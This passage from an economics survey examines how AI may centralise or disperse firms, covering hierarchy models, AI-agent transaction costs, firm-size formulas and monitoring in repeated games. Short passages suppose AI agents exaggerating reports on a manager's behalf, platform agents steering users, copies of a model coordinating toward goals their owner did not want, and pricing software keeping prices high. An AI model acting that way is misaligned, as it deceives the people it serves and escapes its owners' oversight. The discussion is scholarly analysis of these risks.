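Headquarters may own all the relevant knowledge and still be unable to make use of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to N managers and let headquarters process only K of their cafés. Central ownership is then better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, the second bracket is about 1.2, and the threshold depends mostly on the share of cafés that headquarters can handle.

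| Cafés that headquarters can process | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 25 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

When K is 10, central ownership is justified if joint direction makes a manager's effort twelve times as productive. If AI raises K to 100, an improvement of a little over 20 per cent is enough. These conditions are again sufficient but not necessary, so a chain with a λ of 5 and a K of 10 might already do better under one owner.

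A firm could move from local to central ownership gradually. For example, a headquarters that can handle ten cafés could buy those ten and leave the other ninety alone. The table may suggest a sudden switch, but only because the formula compares headquarters owning every café with headquarters owning none. In a simpler version of the model, which Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) presented at a workshop, knowledge moves to the centre gradually as K rises.

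The formula also uses the same λ whether headquarters combines two cafés or a hundred, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit is a strong assumption. Suppose that the hundred cafés are in ten towns, and that joint direction helps only within a town, where cafés can share bakers and staff. Ten regional owners who could each process ten cafés would need a λ of only 1.24, compared with 12 for a national headquarters with the same capacity. Even with a better AI system, the national headquarters would then have no advantage over the ten regional owners.

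When a manager joins the business in random order and headquarters is already there, some of the other 99 managers usually are too. But the formula also treats every such group short of the full hundred as if it contained only her and headquarters. This makes no difference with two cafés, but with a hundred she is alone with headquarters in only one of every 4,950 such cases. In the rest, other cafés are available for joint direction even if their managers own them. If any two cafés are enough to earn the full λ, as a uniform λ implies, a manager who owns her café misses almost none of the gain. Even with unlimited processing, central ownership then improves her incentives only if λ exceeds 1 + αN(N + 1)/2. For two cafés this is still 1 + 3α, but for a hundred cafés with α at 0.2 it is 1,011. The case for centralising a large chain therefore has to rest much more on what headquarters invests,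 perhaps in a forecasting system that every café can use, than on the managers' effort.

### Goldfarb's reply

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of the model, Goldfarb argues that AI could also disperse decisions. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge belongs to the headquarters staff who understand marketing and supply chains, while the manual already spells out many local decisions. If AI can pass on headquarters' skills, a café owner may be able to forecast demand and manage her stock without belonging to a franchise.

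Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow outwards, but think the centre would still have the advantage where λ is high and α is low. That does not fully answer Goldfarb, who in effect argues that AI will raise α, because he expects one person with AI to be able to do what used to take whole departments. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold for two cafés rises from 1.6 to 3.4.

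Goldfarb also points out that platforms such as Shopify and Amazon's marketplace give small sellers shared tools for logistics, payments and analysis but leave business decisions to them. If independent cafés can get most of the benefits of coordination from a platform, they gain less from having a single owner, which amounts to a lower λ. But the platform's operator would still hold much of the information, as in any online marketplace.

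He thinks access to AI could also spread quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launching, and by late 2024, 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. This is a good reason to doubt that only headquarters will have capable AI. But a café owner with the same AI model as a chain does not have the sales records of the chain's other 99 cafés, so equal access to AI would not make them equally well informed.

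Some of the disagreement is about what counts as centralisation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention Sam Altman's prediction of one-person companies worth a billion dollars when discussing how AI may amplify concentration, while Goldfarb says it could equally be radical decentralisation. One person would have all the decision rights in such a company, but if thousands of these companies competed with today's corporations, ownership across the economy could be more dispersed than it is now.

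Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list exceptions of their own. AI may do badly in rare situations that its training data hardly cover, such as an unusual medical scan, and people may be better at work that depends on touch or on reading faces. They expect people's advantages in both areas to shrink as AI improves. Communication delays will still require some decisions to be made on the spot. A rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth, and a trading program may have to act within a fraction of a second. But a company can own and program the machine that makes these decisions, so this exception need not give local people any control.

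The remaining exceptions depend less on what AI can do. Competition law may block mergers, privacy law may stop a company from pooling data, and licensing rules may require a human pilot or doctor. People may also want a human judge to pass sentence even if a machine would do it as well. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect much more centralised decision-making overall, though they think local decisions may have an advantage in turbulent periods.

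### Passing hard problems upwards

In the theory that began with Garicano's *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000), experts are scarce and it is hard to find out who can solve a given problem. Workers therefore learn to deal with common problems and pass the others to a specialist. Ownership and bargaining play little part. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of this research by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, reports that early empirical studies confirm many of the theory's main implications.

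Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a simple version. Each worker tackles one problem and can solve a share z of the problems that come up. She asks for help with the rest, and each request takes up a fraction h of the specialist's time. A specialist can therefore support

n = 1/(h(1 − z))

workers. If workers can solve 80 per cent of problems and each request takes a tenth of the specialist's time, she can support 50 of them. If she can solve 98 per cent of problems, the team solves 49, compared with about 41 if all 51 people worked separately.

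Suppose a manager supports 50 workers and handles the one problem in five that they cannot solve themselves. AI could enable her to support 100 workers in two ways. It could halve the time she spends on each problem, in which case she would still handle one in five. Or it could help workers solve 90 per cent of problems themselves, leaving her with one in ten. The organisation chart would look the same in both cases, but workers would settle more for themselves in the second. A manager who has more people under her has therefore not necessarily gained or lost decision rights.

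Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same knowledge and run on computing power that is plentiful compared with human time. If the agents can work independently but know only as much as ordinary workers, they take over routine work and some people move up into problem-solving. The best specialists start supervising AI, so the people still doing routine work get help from less knowledgeable specialists and become less productive. If the agents know as much as specialists, workers take their hard problems to AI and some human specialists go back to routine work.

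The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases. Suppose the specialist in the example replaces her 50 workers with 50 AI agents that can also solve 80 per cent of problems. Competition sets the rent of each agent at 0.8 of a solved problem, because that is what it could produce unaided. She then earns 50 × (0.98 − 0.80) = 9 solved problems, compared with 0.98 if she worked alone. If a rule or technical limit allowed AI only to give advice, the least knowledgeable people would gain most, because AI would help them without competing for their work, but total output would be lower.

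These results show who would handle the hard problems, but not who would control the AI. In the model, every firm rents the same AI at a market price, and nobody can influence its answers. If one company supplied the AI that solved everyone's hardest problems, that company would gain a kind of central control that the model leaves out.

Ranking everyone on a single scale of knowledge is another simplification. *The Turing Valley* (2024) gives people and AI two kinds of knowledge, so neither has to be better overall. A firm that uses both people and AI can solve some problems that neither could solve alone. For example, an AI system might know the tax code better than any accountant, while the accountant knows which of a client's records to trust. In that situation, neither giving every hard problem to AI nor giving them all to people is best.

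### Managers who exaggerate

People in these hierarchies ask for help honestly. The managers in the model by Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, shade the truth to get their way. One owner has two divisions, so the question is only about decision rights. Each division wants its decision, d, to suit its own local conditions, θ, but both lose money if their decisions differ. The first division's loss is

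(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²,

where δ is the importance of coordination. Each manager knows only their own local conditions. They put a weight w on their own division's profits and 1 − w on the other's, with w between a half and one. Either headquarters decides for both divisions after hearing from the managers, or the managers talk to each other and then decide for themselves.

Suppose a carmaker's American customers want a car 20 centimetres longer than average. The American manager expects headquarters to compromise so that the two divisions can share parts, so she has a reason to exaggerate. If w is 0.6 and δ is 1, she would like headquarters to believe the figure is 22.5 centimetres. If δ is 10, headquarters cares more about compromise, and she would like it to believe 23.8. Headquarters knows she has this motive, so she can credibly convey only a rough range.

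She has an even stronger motive to mislead the European manager, who cares less about her division than headquarters does. But this motive weakens as coordination becomes more important, because the European manager becomes more willing to adjust to her. Her claim falls from 25.2 centimetres when δ is 1 to 24.1 when δ is 10. A greater need for coordination therefore makes managers less informative with headquarters but more informative with each other.

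As a result, a strong need for coordination does not always favour central decisions. If w is below 17/28, or about 0.61, letting the managers decide is better, however large δ is. Headquarters does better only if the managers are biased enough and coordination matters enough. The result is weaker when one manager moves first or the divisions differ in size, though nearly unbiased managers can still do better than headquarters if the divisions are not too different in size.

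Alonso and colleagues' formulas also give the size of the losses. The losses below are for a δ of 1, on a scale where the combined variance of the two divisions' local conditions is 100.

| Who decides, and what they know | Loss if w = 0.6 | Loss if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, from managers' reports | 42.1 | 46.0 |
| Managers, from each other's reports | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Headquarters, with full information | 40.0 | 40.0 |
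| Managers, with full information | 40.2 | 44.4 |

When w is 0.6, the managers do better than headquarters, but only by a tenth of a point. Reducing their bias would matter much more than changing who decides. General Motors had paid some managers a share of their own division's profits, regardless of how the whole company performed. It reduced this bias with a bonus plan that also rewarded contributions to the company's profits, and it set up committees where engineers from different divisions could exchange information. Its president, Alfred Sloan, thought the plan did almost as much as the committees to make decentralisation work.

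### Would AI make the reports honest?

AI would improve central decisions in this model only if it let headquarters see local conditions without relying on what managers say. If it did so completely, central decisions would have the lowest losses in both columns of the table. Easier communication would not help, because the model already assumes that communicating takes no effort.

As with reports to a central planner, AI could check records of what has happened more easily than claims about something untried, such as a car that nobody has built. Managers would still have some influence over which trials to run and what to record. A manager could also use an AI agent to write her reports. If its job were to get the best result for her division, it would have the same reason to exaggerate as she does, and would probably be better at it.

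The model excludes rules that reward honesty because headquarters cannot commit to following them. If it could, central decisions would never do worse than local ones. Software that followed a fixed, published rule might make this commitment possible, but only if headquarters could not change the rule after receiving the reports.

If AI could measure how much each manager helped or harmed the other division, the company could also change managers' pay to reward them for its overall results without letting them free-ride on others' work. If w is a half, nobody has a reason to exaggerate, and in the model there is no reason to prefer either headquarters or the managers as decision-makers.

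Even honest managers with identical goals have to find out what their colleagues are doing. *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) models a team in which finding out takes up scarce attention. A person who adapts to local conditions can leave her work mismatched with that of colleagues who don't hear about it. If these mismatches matter four times as much as a poor fit with local conditions, someone whose colleagues never learn what she has done should make only 20 per cent of the adjustment her local conditions call for. If they learn about it 90 per cent of the time, she should make 71 per cent of the adjustment.

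When attention is scarce, the best organisation concentrates it on a few people, who can respond freely to what they see, while everyone else stays close to a plan. More people can take the initiative when attention is plentiful, and AI could make this possible by keeping everyone informed of their colleagues' choices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reach the opposite conclusion about better information processing because they assume that headquarters uses it to direct more cafés. If café managers used it to keep track of one another's choices, they could make more decisions themselves.

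## Models of firm size and markets when AI agents do the transacting

Café managers can keep track of one another's choices without working for the same company. If AI agents could find suppliers, agree terms and check deliveries for a few cents, a hundred independent cafés might together do what a chain does now. But agents that work well together might also let one chain run ten thousand cafés. Economists have made a serious case for each outcome. The case for smaller firms is that AI could lower the cost of dealing with outsiders, and the case for larger ones is that it could lower the cost of running a large organisation. Both cases are mainly about how much activity one owner brings together.

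### Cheaper dealing with outsiders

The argument that computers will shrink firms is older than the web. Malone, Yates and Benjamin's *Electronic markets and electronic hierarchies* (1987) predicted that information technology would increase the share of coordination done by markets rather than managers. Coase had left open whether firms would grow or shrink, because an invention like the telephone makes both kinds of coordination cheaper. Malone and his colleagues predicted a shift towards markets because they also considered production costs. An outside specialist with many customers can often make a part more cheaply than the buyer could, but is more expensive to find and deal with.

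Suppose a firm can make a part for $10 plus $1 of internal coordination, or buy it from a specialist for $8 plus $4 of searching and bargaining. It makes the part, because $11 is less than $12. If computers halve the costs of coordination, searching and bargaining, making the part costs $10.50 and buying it costs $10, so the firm buys. This result depends on the specialist being able to produce the part for less. It is also of little use for predicting what happens when a buyer already depends on one supplier, such as a power plant built beside its only coal mine.

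In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI agents. Learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance are mostly office work, which they think agents could do at very low marginal cost. They expect large shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy, but do not claim that every shift will be towards smaller firms.

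Most simply, AI agents can help with search by asking for many quotes at once, which makes some errands worthwhile that nobody would have bothered with before. They could also bargain for longer, because people settle partly to save time, while an agent is limited mainly by computing power. An agent could start negotiating a holiday rental about 18 months ahead and keep many such negotiations open for months. Agents could also ask questions that people avoid. For example, a job applicant may not dare to ask about maternity leave in case the employer concludes that she plans to have a child. If both sides commit their agents in advance to asking every question the law allows, the question reveals nothing about her.

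An agent also has to know what its user wants. This is fairly easy when the user is selling a house and mostly cares about the price and the speed of the sale. It is much harder when the user is buying one and may care about dozens of things. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an infinite population for a partner on people's behalf, but each clone represents its owner with slight errors. When enough traits matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person than by relying on a clone. The economist David Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published comment on Shahidi and colleagues, notes that people are often unsure of their own preferences. He thinks it is fair to compare an agent's results with what the person would have managed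 alone, and that an agent may help her work out what she wants.

If agents can learn preferences well, markets could use matching methods that are currently too demanding for people. One is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each applicant applies to her first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants so far and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This repeats until the applications stop, at which point no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the match they got. Each side needs a long ranking of the other, which an agent could compile from a written description of what someone is looking for. Such a market could serve thousands of small firms, but it needs a clearing house that holds everyone's rankings, so ownership could become more dispersed while information becomes more concentrated.

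Strangers also need to know who they are dealing with. One person could run a thousand agents and pass them off as a thousand customers, which is called a Sybil attack. Shahidi and colleagues discuss platform logins, government digital identities and iris scans that show someone is a unique human. If reputations and credentials were attached to such identities, negotiating even small purchases could become worthwhile.

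### Congestion and hidden prices

When requests become easy to make, they can overload a market or public body. This overload, called congestion, can keep transaction costs high even when messages are easy to send. A simple job market shows how it arises.

Suppose 100 people want work, 100 employers have one vacancy each, and each employer has time to read five applications. When an application takes an evening to write, each person applies for the five jobs she wants most, and employers read every application. If AI makes applications take almost no time to write, everyone sends 50. Each employer now gets 50 and reads five at random. Each person still has five applications read on average, but these are a random selection from the 50 she sent instead of her five top choices. Employers spend the same time reading and learn less about who is keen.

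No applicant gains by sending fewer applications, whatever the others do. If everyone else sends 50, someone who goes back to five will have half an application read on average. If everyone else sends five, someone who sends 50 will have about 42 read. So this is a cooperation problem, like the one facing the two men in the boat, and telling applicants more about one another's plans will not solve it.

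Employers could use AI to read all 50 applications. That would help if the letters still contained useful information, but they no longer show that the writer is serious, as a letter that took an evening did. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to bring back some of the lost friction, for example by charging people to post. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI agents for collecting their pages. In the example, a fee that made a sixth application not worth sending would restore the original outcome, though it would also put off people who are short of money.

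Congestion matters for firm size because it makes a market harder to use even as each message gets easier to send. An employer with too many applications may promote someone it already knows. A buyer with 5,000 machine-written bids may stay with its old supplier or make the part itself. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether congestion could cancel out the gains from easier search.

Sellers can also make prices harder to compare, perhaps by moving part of the price into fees or offering slightly different bundles. Shahidi and colleagues expect some firms to do more of this as agents get better at comparing prices. They note that price differences between shops largely survived the internet, though many economists had expected it to end them. Better search can raise prices when products differ, because a buyer who has found exactly what she wants is less willing to switch to something cheaper.

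Much depends on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring themselves from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A platform's agent has better access to the site's data and tools, but it may steer people towards what the platform wants to sell. Rothschild expects users' own agents to win eventually by dealing directly with businesses' agents, but he thinks platforms have a strong reason to prevent this. Agents that can all talk to each other in ordinary language would make it easy to leave a platform, so its operator may restrict them to keep switching costs high, which would keep transactions expensive even though the technology could make them cheap.

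### The headless firm

*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) describes in more detail how a company might split into separate parts. Klein and Wieczorek are founders of a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business. In their design, a user says what she wants, and a thin layer of shared technical standards passes the work to competing specialist agents.

If specialists each connect once to a shared standard, they don't need a separate connection between every pair. Linking cafés through a headquarters reduces the number of connections in the same way, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count as a reason to expect gains from central direction. Klein and Wieczorek's standard would achieve the same reduction without a common owner.

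Someone still has to check the work. In their model, the cost of checking a job that involves k specialists is

bk^γ + dqk².

The first part covers checks that can be reused from job to job, and grows slowly if γ is below 1. The second covers conflicts between specialists, where q is the share of them whose work must agree with that of others. If b and d are 1 and γ is a half, going from 4 specialists to 16 doubles the cost when q is zero, but raises it from 3.6 to 29.6 when q is 0.1. This is why Klein and Wieczorek expect the design to suit research and analysis better than a bank's ledger, where all the entries have to agree.

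They assume that γ is below 1 without deriving it. They also say that the design loses its advantage if q grows in proportion to the number of specialists available, but q is a share and cannot exceed 1. In their formula, even a constant q above zero makes the second part dominate once jobs involve enough specialists.

Klein and Wieczorek expect firms to shrink in some industries and grow in others. In law, medicine and software, knowledge changes so fast that a firm must keep rewriting its internal tools, while an outside specialist can spread that cost over many clients. In logistics and manufacturing, where methods are more stable, they expect firms to grow because AI will help managers supervise more people. They also predict a few enormous companies in the middle layer, surrounded by many tiny specialists.

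In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) explain why open standards might not keep that middle layer neutral. The company whose agent receives the user's request can change which specialist the agent tries first, or build its own substitute. Even if the company isn't allowed to train on customers' data, it sees which services people use and where those services fail. A specialist can connect to such an agent freely and still depend on the agent's owner for almost every customer. Ownership would then be formally dispersed, but one company would hold much of the information and decide who got the work.

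### Better coordination inside the firm

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), written at Google DeepMind, models how large a firm could become if its members worked together much better, a question the preceding arguments don't cover. The model separates competence, meaning skill at tasks such as coding and writing, from coordination, meaning how well a member works with others. A firm's size is its number of members, who may be people or copies of an AI model.

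In their main example, output per member is

L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^y ÷ (1 + m),

where L is the firm's competence, m is its size and y is its members' average coordination. The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in small firms and then levels off. Its strength is φ, which they set at 1.75. The third factor is what members gain by building on one another's work, and the division by 1 + m is the loss from spreading attention over more colleagues.

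If y is below 1, that loss eventually outweighs the gains. Output per member is highest where its slope is zero, which gives a best size of

m* = φ/(1 − y) − 1.

| Average coordination, y | Best size, m* | Output per member at best size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.76 × L |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.91 × L |
| 0.97 | 57.3 | 4.94 × L |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.41 × L |

The formula for a firm's best size does not include its members' competence. If every member becomes twice as competent, the firm produces twice as much, but its best size stays the same.

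The best firm size responds much more strongly to coordination than output per member does. Raising y from 0.97 to 0.99 triples the best size but adds less than 10 per cent to output per member. When y is 0.97, a firm of 20 produces only about 2 per cent less per member than a firm of 57. Competition law, or an owner's preference for small teams, could easily outweigh so small a difference. The formula is therefore better at showing whether there is pressure on firms to grow or shrink than at predicting how large they will be.

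Once y passes 1, a firm has no best size. Each extra member adds more to what the others can do than it takes away by using their attention, so output per member keeps rising until the firm runs out of customers. Imas and colleagues call AI of this kind supercooperative. The gains can be slow. With y at 1.05, going from a thousand agents to a million raises output per agent by about 41 per cent, but that is enough for the largest firm to undercut all the others.

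People probably cannot reach this point, because they have limited attention, rely on tacit knowledge and have their own careers to consider. Copies of one AI model could hand over their entire working state and pursue the same objective, but they have not reached this point yet. Today's teams of agents often lose information or duplicate work.

### Four kinds of AI and two kinds of market

Imas and colleagues test different kinds of AI in an economy of 14 people. Six are coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six are writers with the opposite scores. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills, which penalises weakness in either task. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of coders and writers has 5. An AI model can therefore be more competent than any one person but less competent than a team. The other two people are coordinators,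 who score only 1 at each task but have a y of 0.97, compared with 0.75 for the specialists.

The firms can sell in two markets. The deep market has more buyers than any ordinary firm could supply. In the niche market, buyers together want at most 200 units at any price. Wages below are given as multiples of the cost of running one copy of the AI, and anyone can earn 0.25 outside these firms.

| Kind of AI | Its competence and coordination | Deep market | Niche market | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage |
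|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Two firms of 7 people | Nobody serves it | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 and 0.78 | AI firms of 7, and all 14 people | AI firms of 7 | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Supercompetent | 12 and 0.78 | AI firms of 7, and the coordinators | Two firms of 6 people, and a little AI | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 and 1.60 | One giant AI firm | Mostly firms of 6 or 7 people | 0.41 | 0.25 |
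| Superintelligent | 12 and 1.05 | One giant AI firm | Two firms of 6 people, and a little AI | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that at least matches the average person working alone, in both competence and coordination. Raising its competence sevenfold leaves AI firms with seven members. Raising its coordination past 1 results in one firm controlling the whole deep market, even though the AI is no better at coding or writing. Human firms survive in the niche market because it is too small for a very large firm to exploit its advantage.

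Coordinators earn more than specialists when AI is very competent but coordinates only moderately well, because they make many capable agents more productive. When AI coordinates better than the coordinators, about half of them lose their jobs, and with superintelligent AI both do. All 12 specialists keep working in every case, for much lower wages. The price of what they produce also falls, so a specialist's wage would buy about 14 units of it in every row of the table. Specialists are still poorer if rent and food, which the model does not include, do not get cheaper.

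Making AI better at tasks can shrink firms if AI coordinates worse than people, because firms then use more AI and their average coordination ability, y, falls. Suppose y is 0.9 for people and 0.7 for AI. A firm that is half AI has an average y of 0.8 and a best size of nearly 8. If AI's task skills improve and the firm becomes four-fifths AI, the average falls to 0.74 and the best size to less than 6. When AI coordinates better than people, growth leads to more growth, because coordination matters more in a larger firm, so the firm uses more AI, which makes it worth growing again.

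People can lose work gradually or all at once. Imas and colleagues show both in a version of their model where the outside wage is 1. In one case, AI that already coordinates well becomes slightly more competent, and a firm that mixes humans and AI gradually cuts its human specialists from 4.6 to zero. In the other, only the AI's coordination improves. When coordination reaches about 0.85, all-AI firms become cheaper than human firms, and employment of human specialists drops from 12 to zero. The AI firms have only about 11 members at that point, so sudden job losses don't require very large firms.

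Past the threshold, a giant firm may need fewer agents as their coordination improves further, because fewer can produce everything customers want. The firm would then shrink while still supplying the whole market.

### Which results depend on the formula

Imas and colleagues call their formula "a little 'ad hoc'" and describe their results as scenarios, not forecasts. The best firm sizes, the wages and the point at which human firms disappear all depend on the formula and the numbers they chose. The threshold at 1 holds more generally. They prove for a wide class of production functions that, as a market grows, each firm's share shrinks towards zero if AI coordination is below the threshold, while almost all output comes from firms about as large as the market if it is above.

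Imas and colleagues assume that an agent's competence has no direct effect on firm size. This would fail if, for example, an agent that wrote better also left clearer notes for its colleagues. Imas and colleagues also name obstacles to a single giant firm, including regulation, capacity limits, rigid supply contracts and competition among AI providers.

The giant firm in this model has little power, because an outsider could offer to replace the whole industry whenever customers and workers would accept better terms. Every firm therefore breaks even. In reality, a giant firm might own data centres that a rival would need years to match, and it could raise its prices in the meantime.

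The model also has no cost of buying from another firm, while Shahidi and colleagues have no formula for how the cost of running a firm changes with its size. Each analysis leaves out the cost that the other covers, so both could be right about their own half of Coase's comparison. Better communication between agents would probably lower both costs. Two companies that rent the same AI model could exchange complete working files as easily as two departments of one company, but they would often refuse, because each has secrets to protect and profits to gain at the other's expense. The lasting advantage of common ownership may therefore lie more in shared interests than in better communication.

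### What could limit or replace the firm

A firm's AI agents may not share its owner's interests either. Hadfield and Koh compare an AI system's instructions to an incomplete contract, because no designer can specify what the system should do in every situation. A thousand copies of one model might work together perfectly towards a goal their owner did not want. In Imas and colleagues' terms, the copies would coordinate well with one another, but the owner would be wise to keep the firm small enough to check.

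Markets can also work less well when buyers' agents all make the same mistake. Suppose each of 1,000 shoppers has an agent that misjudges what a product is worth to her, typically by $10 in either direction. If the mistakes are independent, the average error will usually be around 30 cents, and the price will still roughly reflect what people want. If all the agents run on one model that overrates the product by $10, the average error is $10 however many shoppers there are. Hadfield and Koh warn that prices could then stop conveying the information Hayek valued them for. Buying from many small firms would offer little protection if all the buyers relied on the same AI.

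They also ask how the law should redraw the boundary of the firm, and what legal infrastructure would give AI agents good incentives. These questions matter because a company not only coordinates work but also owns property, signs contracts and can be made to pay for damage. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, think this legal role will keep some firms intact even when their technical work is split among outside suppliers. An accounting firm can buy a service that extracts figures from invoices, because errors cost little to find and the supplier can accept responsibility for them. It cannot so easily outsource signing an audit. They expect work to stay inside a firm where checking is expensive or responsibility is hard to transfer. This might preserve the firm as a legal body with only a few people, whose main job is to take responsibility for what agents do.

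### Measurements that would separate the predictions

Counting employees will not show which argument is right, because both are compatible with companies employing fewer people. A company that cuts its staff from 100 to 10 may have handed the work to outside suppliers, or it may be running 5,000 agents of its own. Imas and colleagues therefore want firm-level data that count people and rented computing power together. The share of its inputs a company buys from other firms would show how much of the work it had outsourced.

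| What to measure | If cheap transacting shrinks firms | If better coordination enlarges them |
|---|---|---|
| People and AI agents working under one owner | Fewer | More |
| Share of a firm's inputs bought from other firms | Rises | Falls |
| Full cost of an outside purchase, compared with doing the same job inside | Falls | Rises |
| Largest firm's share of big markets | Steady or falling | Rises sharply once coordination passes the threshold |

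To measure coordination, Imas and colleagues propose tracking how output grows with the number of identical AI copies when each gets the same computing power. They cite an early estimate that output is proportional to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling a team adds only 40 to 60 per cent to output. With these exponents, their formula gives a best team size of two to five agents. They caution that the estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner. Even so, if the exponent rose towards 1 with each new generation of models, that would be an early warning of concentration that ordinary tests of coding or writing would miss.

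Klein and Wieczorek propose two measurements for the market side. The work needed to connect one more specialist should stay about the same however many are already connected, and the coordination cost per job should not rise as the network grows. They expect firms to grow where knowledge is stable, whereas Imas and colleagues expect very large firms where markets are large. A large market with fast-changing knowledge, such as business software, would be a good test of the two forecasts.

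The most direct evidence would come from comparing, every year, the cost of doing the same job in-house and buying it from outside. A company could record what it costs to have a manual translated by its own agent and by an outside supplier's, including the time taken to read useless offers, check the work and argue about mistakes. It could then see which cost falls faster, which is what matters in Coase's comparison, and whether the answer is the same for a translation as for a part that only one customer can use.

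## Theory of cooperation when machines monitor, commit and bargain

Companies with different owners can work together if each expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Institutional economics, the study of the rules under which people trade and organise, offers five main reasons they might expect this: they will deal with each other again, they can monitor each other, they can punish cheating, others will hear about it, and they share norms about what counts as cheating. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) adds that linking one dealing to others can have the same effect as dealing repeatedly, as when countries negotiate over trade in the World Trade Organization. AI could strengthen or weaken all of these.

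### How likely detection has to be

The prisoner's dilemma shows how the reasons fit together. Each player gets the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation T, which is more than R.

Suppose two players meet repeatedly, and each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. This discount factor is below 1 because people are impatient and the next meeting may never happen. If one player cheats, the other finds out with probability q and then never cooperates again. If the cheating goes undetected, both players carry on as before.

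Cheating once brings an extra T − R now. Detection costs the cheat R − P in every later round, which is worth δ(R − P) + δ²(R − P) + … = δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Since detection happens with probability q, cheating does not pay if

δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R).

If T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and δ is 0.6, a cheater gains 2 immediately but loses 3 in future payoffs if detected, so the probability of detection, q, must be at least 2/3 to remove the gain from cheating. Someone who loses by cheating once also loses by cheating repeatedly, because each further attempt has the same odds.

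| What changes | Lowest q that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% |
| The future matters more (δ = 0.8) | 25% |
| The future matters less (δ = 0.5) | 100% |
| Punishment is harsher (P = 0) | 44% |
| Life after a breakdown is better (P = 2) | No q is high enough |

AI raises q wherever it makes checking cheaper, for example by comparing every delivery, rather than a sample, with the order. It can also raise δ, because a buyer whose software checks a supplier's work every day can respond the next day, so a cheat has less time to profit. But AI agents that can find a new supplier in minutes lower δ, because they make two firms less likely to still be dealing with each other next year.

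Reputation lets a cheat's other partners join in the punishment, provided that they receive an accurate report of the cheating. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The model answered about 96 per cent of factual questions correctly from the originals, but under 60 per cent after eight rewrites. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, so the size of this loss is a poor guide to how much accuracy today's agents would lose. Agents could also avoid the problem by passing on the original record.

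Monitoring can also raise false alarms. Let f be the chance in each round that the monitor reports cheating when nobody has cheated. The condition becomes

δ(q − f)(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ + δf)(T − R),

and with the numbers above, q must be at least 2/3 + 2f. If one round in ten brings a false alarm, the monitor has to catch 87 per cent of real cheating. If more than one in six does, even a monitor that catches every cheat is not good enough. False alarms do twice as much harm here as missed cheating because they also make the relationship less worth protecting. Players could reduce the harm by investigating a report before they punish anyone, but then they need a shared norm about which excuses count. A supplier who delivers late because of a flood may see bad luck where the buyer sees a broken promise.

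### The same condition in a fishery and a cartel

Suppose two villages share a lake and agree to limit their catch. Each earns $3,000 a week if both keep to the limit and $1,000 if both ignore it, while a village that secretly breaks it while the other keeps to it earns $5,000. If δ is 0.6 and a warden notices half of all cheating, the agreement fails, but it holds if cameras on the boats raise detection to 80 per cent.

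Suppose that two cement makers agree to keep their prices high, with the same payoffs in millions. Each could win customers with secret discounts, and each notices only half of the other's. This agreement also fails, but it holds once software compares enough quotes to raise detection to 80 per cent. The condition is the same in both cases because the only payoffs it includes are the two players'. It leaves out the effects on people who buy cement and on anyone who will want to fish in the lake in 20 years' time.

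Better monitoring is therefore good or bad depending on what the cooperation does to everyone else. It also matters who receives the data. A competition authority might want to see every discount itself but keep rival sellers from seeing them. (Pricing software has also learned to keep prices high without any agreement, at least in simulations.)

### Programs that read each other

Players who meet only once have no later rounds in which to punish a cheat. In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), punishment happens within the single round, because each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing. Suppose that Ann and Ben both submit this one:

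*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both cooperate and get 3. If Ben submits anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 1. The same is true for Ann, so neither gains by switching programs. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that others had described the same program as early as 1984. Tennenholtz also proved that programs like these can sustain any outcome the players' strategies can produce, provided it gives each player at least as much as they could secure if everyone else tried to minimise their payoff.

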